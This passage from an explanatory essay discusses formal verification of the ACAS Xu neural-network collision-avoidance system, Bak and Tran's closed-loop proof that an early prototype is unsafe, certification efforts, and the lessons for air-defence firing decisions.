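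Verification has since become much faster. The ACAS Xu networks became a standard benchmark in an annual competition for verification programs, which ran for the sixth time in 2025. Leading programs now answer nearly all the benchmark's questions within minutes. But the networks are small, and large image classifiers remain far harder to verify. Programs can also check only those properties that someone has written down. It is easy to express "never clear an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching" in five numbers, but there is no such definition of "never call a friendly aircraft hostile" in terms of radar echoes.

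### Unsafe once it flies

Each property in the Reluplex paper concerns a single output, but a collision depends on a sequence of outputs. Each second's instruction changes the aircraft's position, which changes the network's next input. A network that alternated between left and right turns could satisfy a rule about each separate instruction while the aircraft flew almost straight ahead. The early ACAS X table had shown this kind of failure, with ten reversals in 21 seconds.

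Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the movement of the aircraft. They divided the possible positions and headings into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find which cells could have led there if the aircraft followed the networks' instructions. Finding no chain of cells that led back to a safe starting distance would have proved the system safe. Where they found such a chain, they made the cells smaller to rule out errors from rounding, until they had paths on which the original networks also led to a collision.

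They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed each instruction at once, and an intruder that flew in a straight line. These assumptions favoured the system, so the collisions can't be blamed on noise, a slow response or an evasive opponent. The result applies to an early prototype, not to equipment in service, and it does not show how often such encounters would occur. But it shows that a system can be unsafe even when all the proofs about one of its components are correct.

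This is close to Perrow's view that complexity belongs to the whole system, though this system had only a network and two aircraft, and the fault didn't come from a chain of broken parts. Analysts could find the fault because they had equations for everything outside the network. Adding a pilot, a controller and a second collision-avoidance unit would make the analysis much harder. Jeannin and colleagues had to leave out the case where both aircraft carry such units.

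### Whether a certified version uses a network

RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards, published its standard for the airliner version of ACAS X in 2018 and for ACAS Xu in 2020. Both use numeric tables. No certified version of either is publicly known to use a neural network.

The table was already a departure for certifiers. Kochenderfer and colleagues warned in 2010 that an engineer might not be able to understand the optimised logic directly, so the safety community would need confidence in the method that produced it. With a network, certifiers would need to trust the training as well as the model and the table. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour and colleagues, 2021) proposed a hybrid that would use the network where analysis had shown its answers were acceptable and the original table everywhere else. This is a form of runtime guard, with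 the advantage that the fallback already gives an answer.

Regulators are still working out general requirements. In November 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation. It covered systems that assist or work with people and left more autonomous ones for later. A joint group of US and European standards bodies has spent several years drafting a process for developing learned components. Engineers can trace each part of ordinary code to a requirement, but they can't do this with a table of weights.

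### What carries over to air defence

Engineers of air-defence weapons could adopt the separation of the model from the costs. The Patriot's written criteria mixed a judgement about how likely a missile was with a judgement about how bad a mistake would be. In the cost approach, a battery should fire when the expected cost of holding fire is greater than the expected cost of firing. With the 10 per cent probability calculated earlier for a steeply descending track that does not reply, that means

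0.1 × cost of a missile getting through > 0.9 × cost of shooting down a friend

so firing is justified only if the first loss is more than nine times as bad as the second. Commanders might disagree about the ratio, but they would have to state it, and an engineer could change it for a different war without searching through rules.

The probabilities are harder to estimate for a weapon, because a hostile aircraft will not report its altitude or agree on whether to climb or descend, as civil aircraft do. TCAS would not have detected the Tornado either, because the Tornado's transponder had failed.

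Airliner movements are also well known. Lincoln Laboratory built its US encounter model from nine months of radar recordings, and airliners will fly much the same way next year. An air force has few recordings of enemy missiles in combat, and a new type of missile can make those recordings misleading. An airliner's next move is uncertain because of turbulence, pilots' habits and controllers' orders, but an enemy would choose its path to exploit the table, so the probabilities in the model would no longer apply.

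An unnecessary instruction to level off takes some of a crew's attention, so the engineers could set the penalty for an alert at a hundredth of the penalty for a near-collision and adjust it over nine rounds. A wrong launch kills people, and the commander can't reverse it a second later the way ACAS X can reverse an instruction.

The launch calculation is the part of a missile battery's software most like collision avoidance. Engineers know how the interceptor behaves and can calculate the correct answers from physics, so they could compute a large table, compress it into a network and check the network against the table. The target may still manoeuvre unpredictably. Classification has no reference table, because speed and altitude do not determine who is flying the aircraft, and no proof about a network's outputs can show that the flights it was trained on resemble those in the next war.
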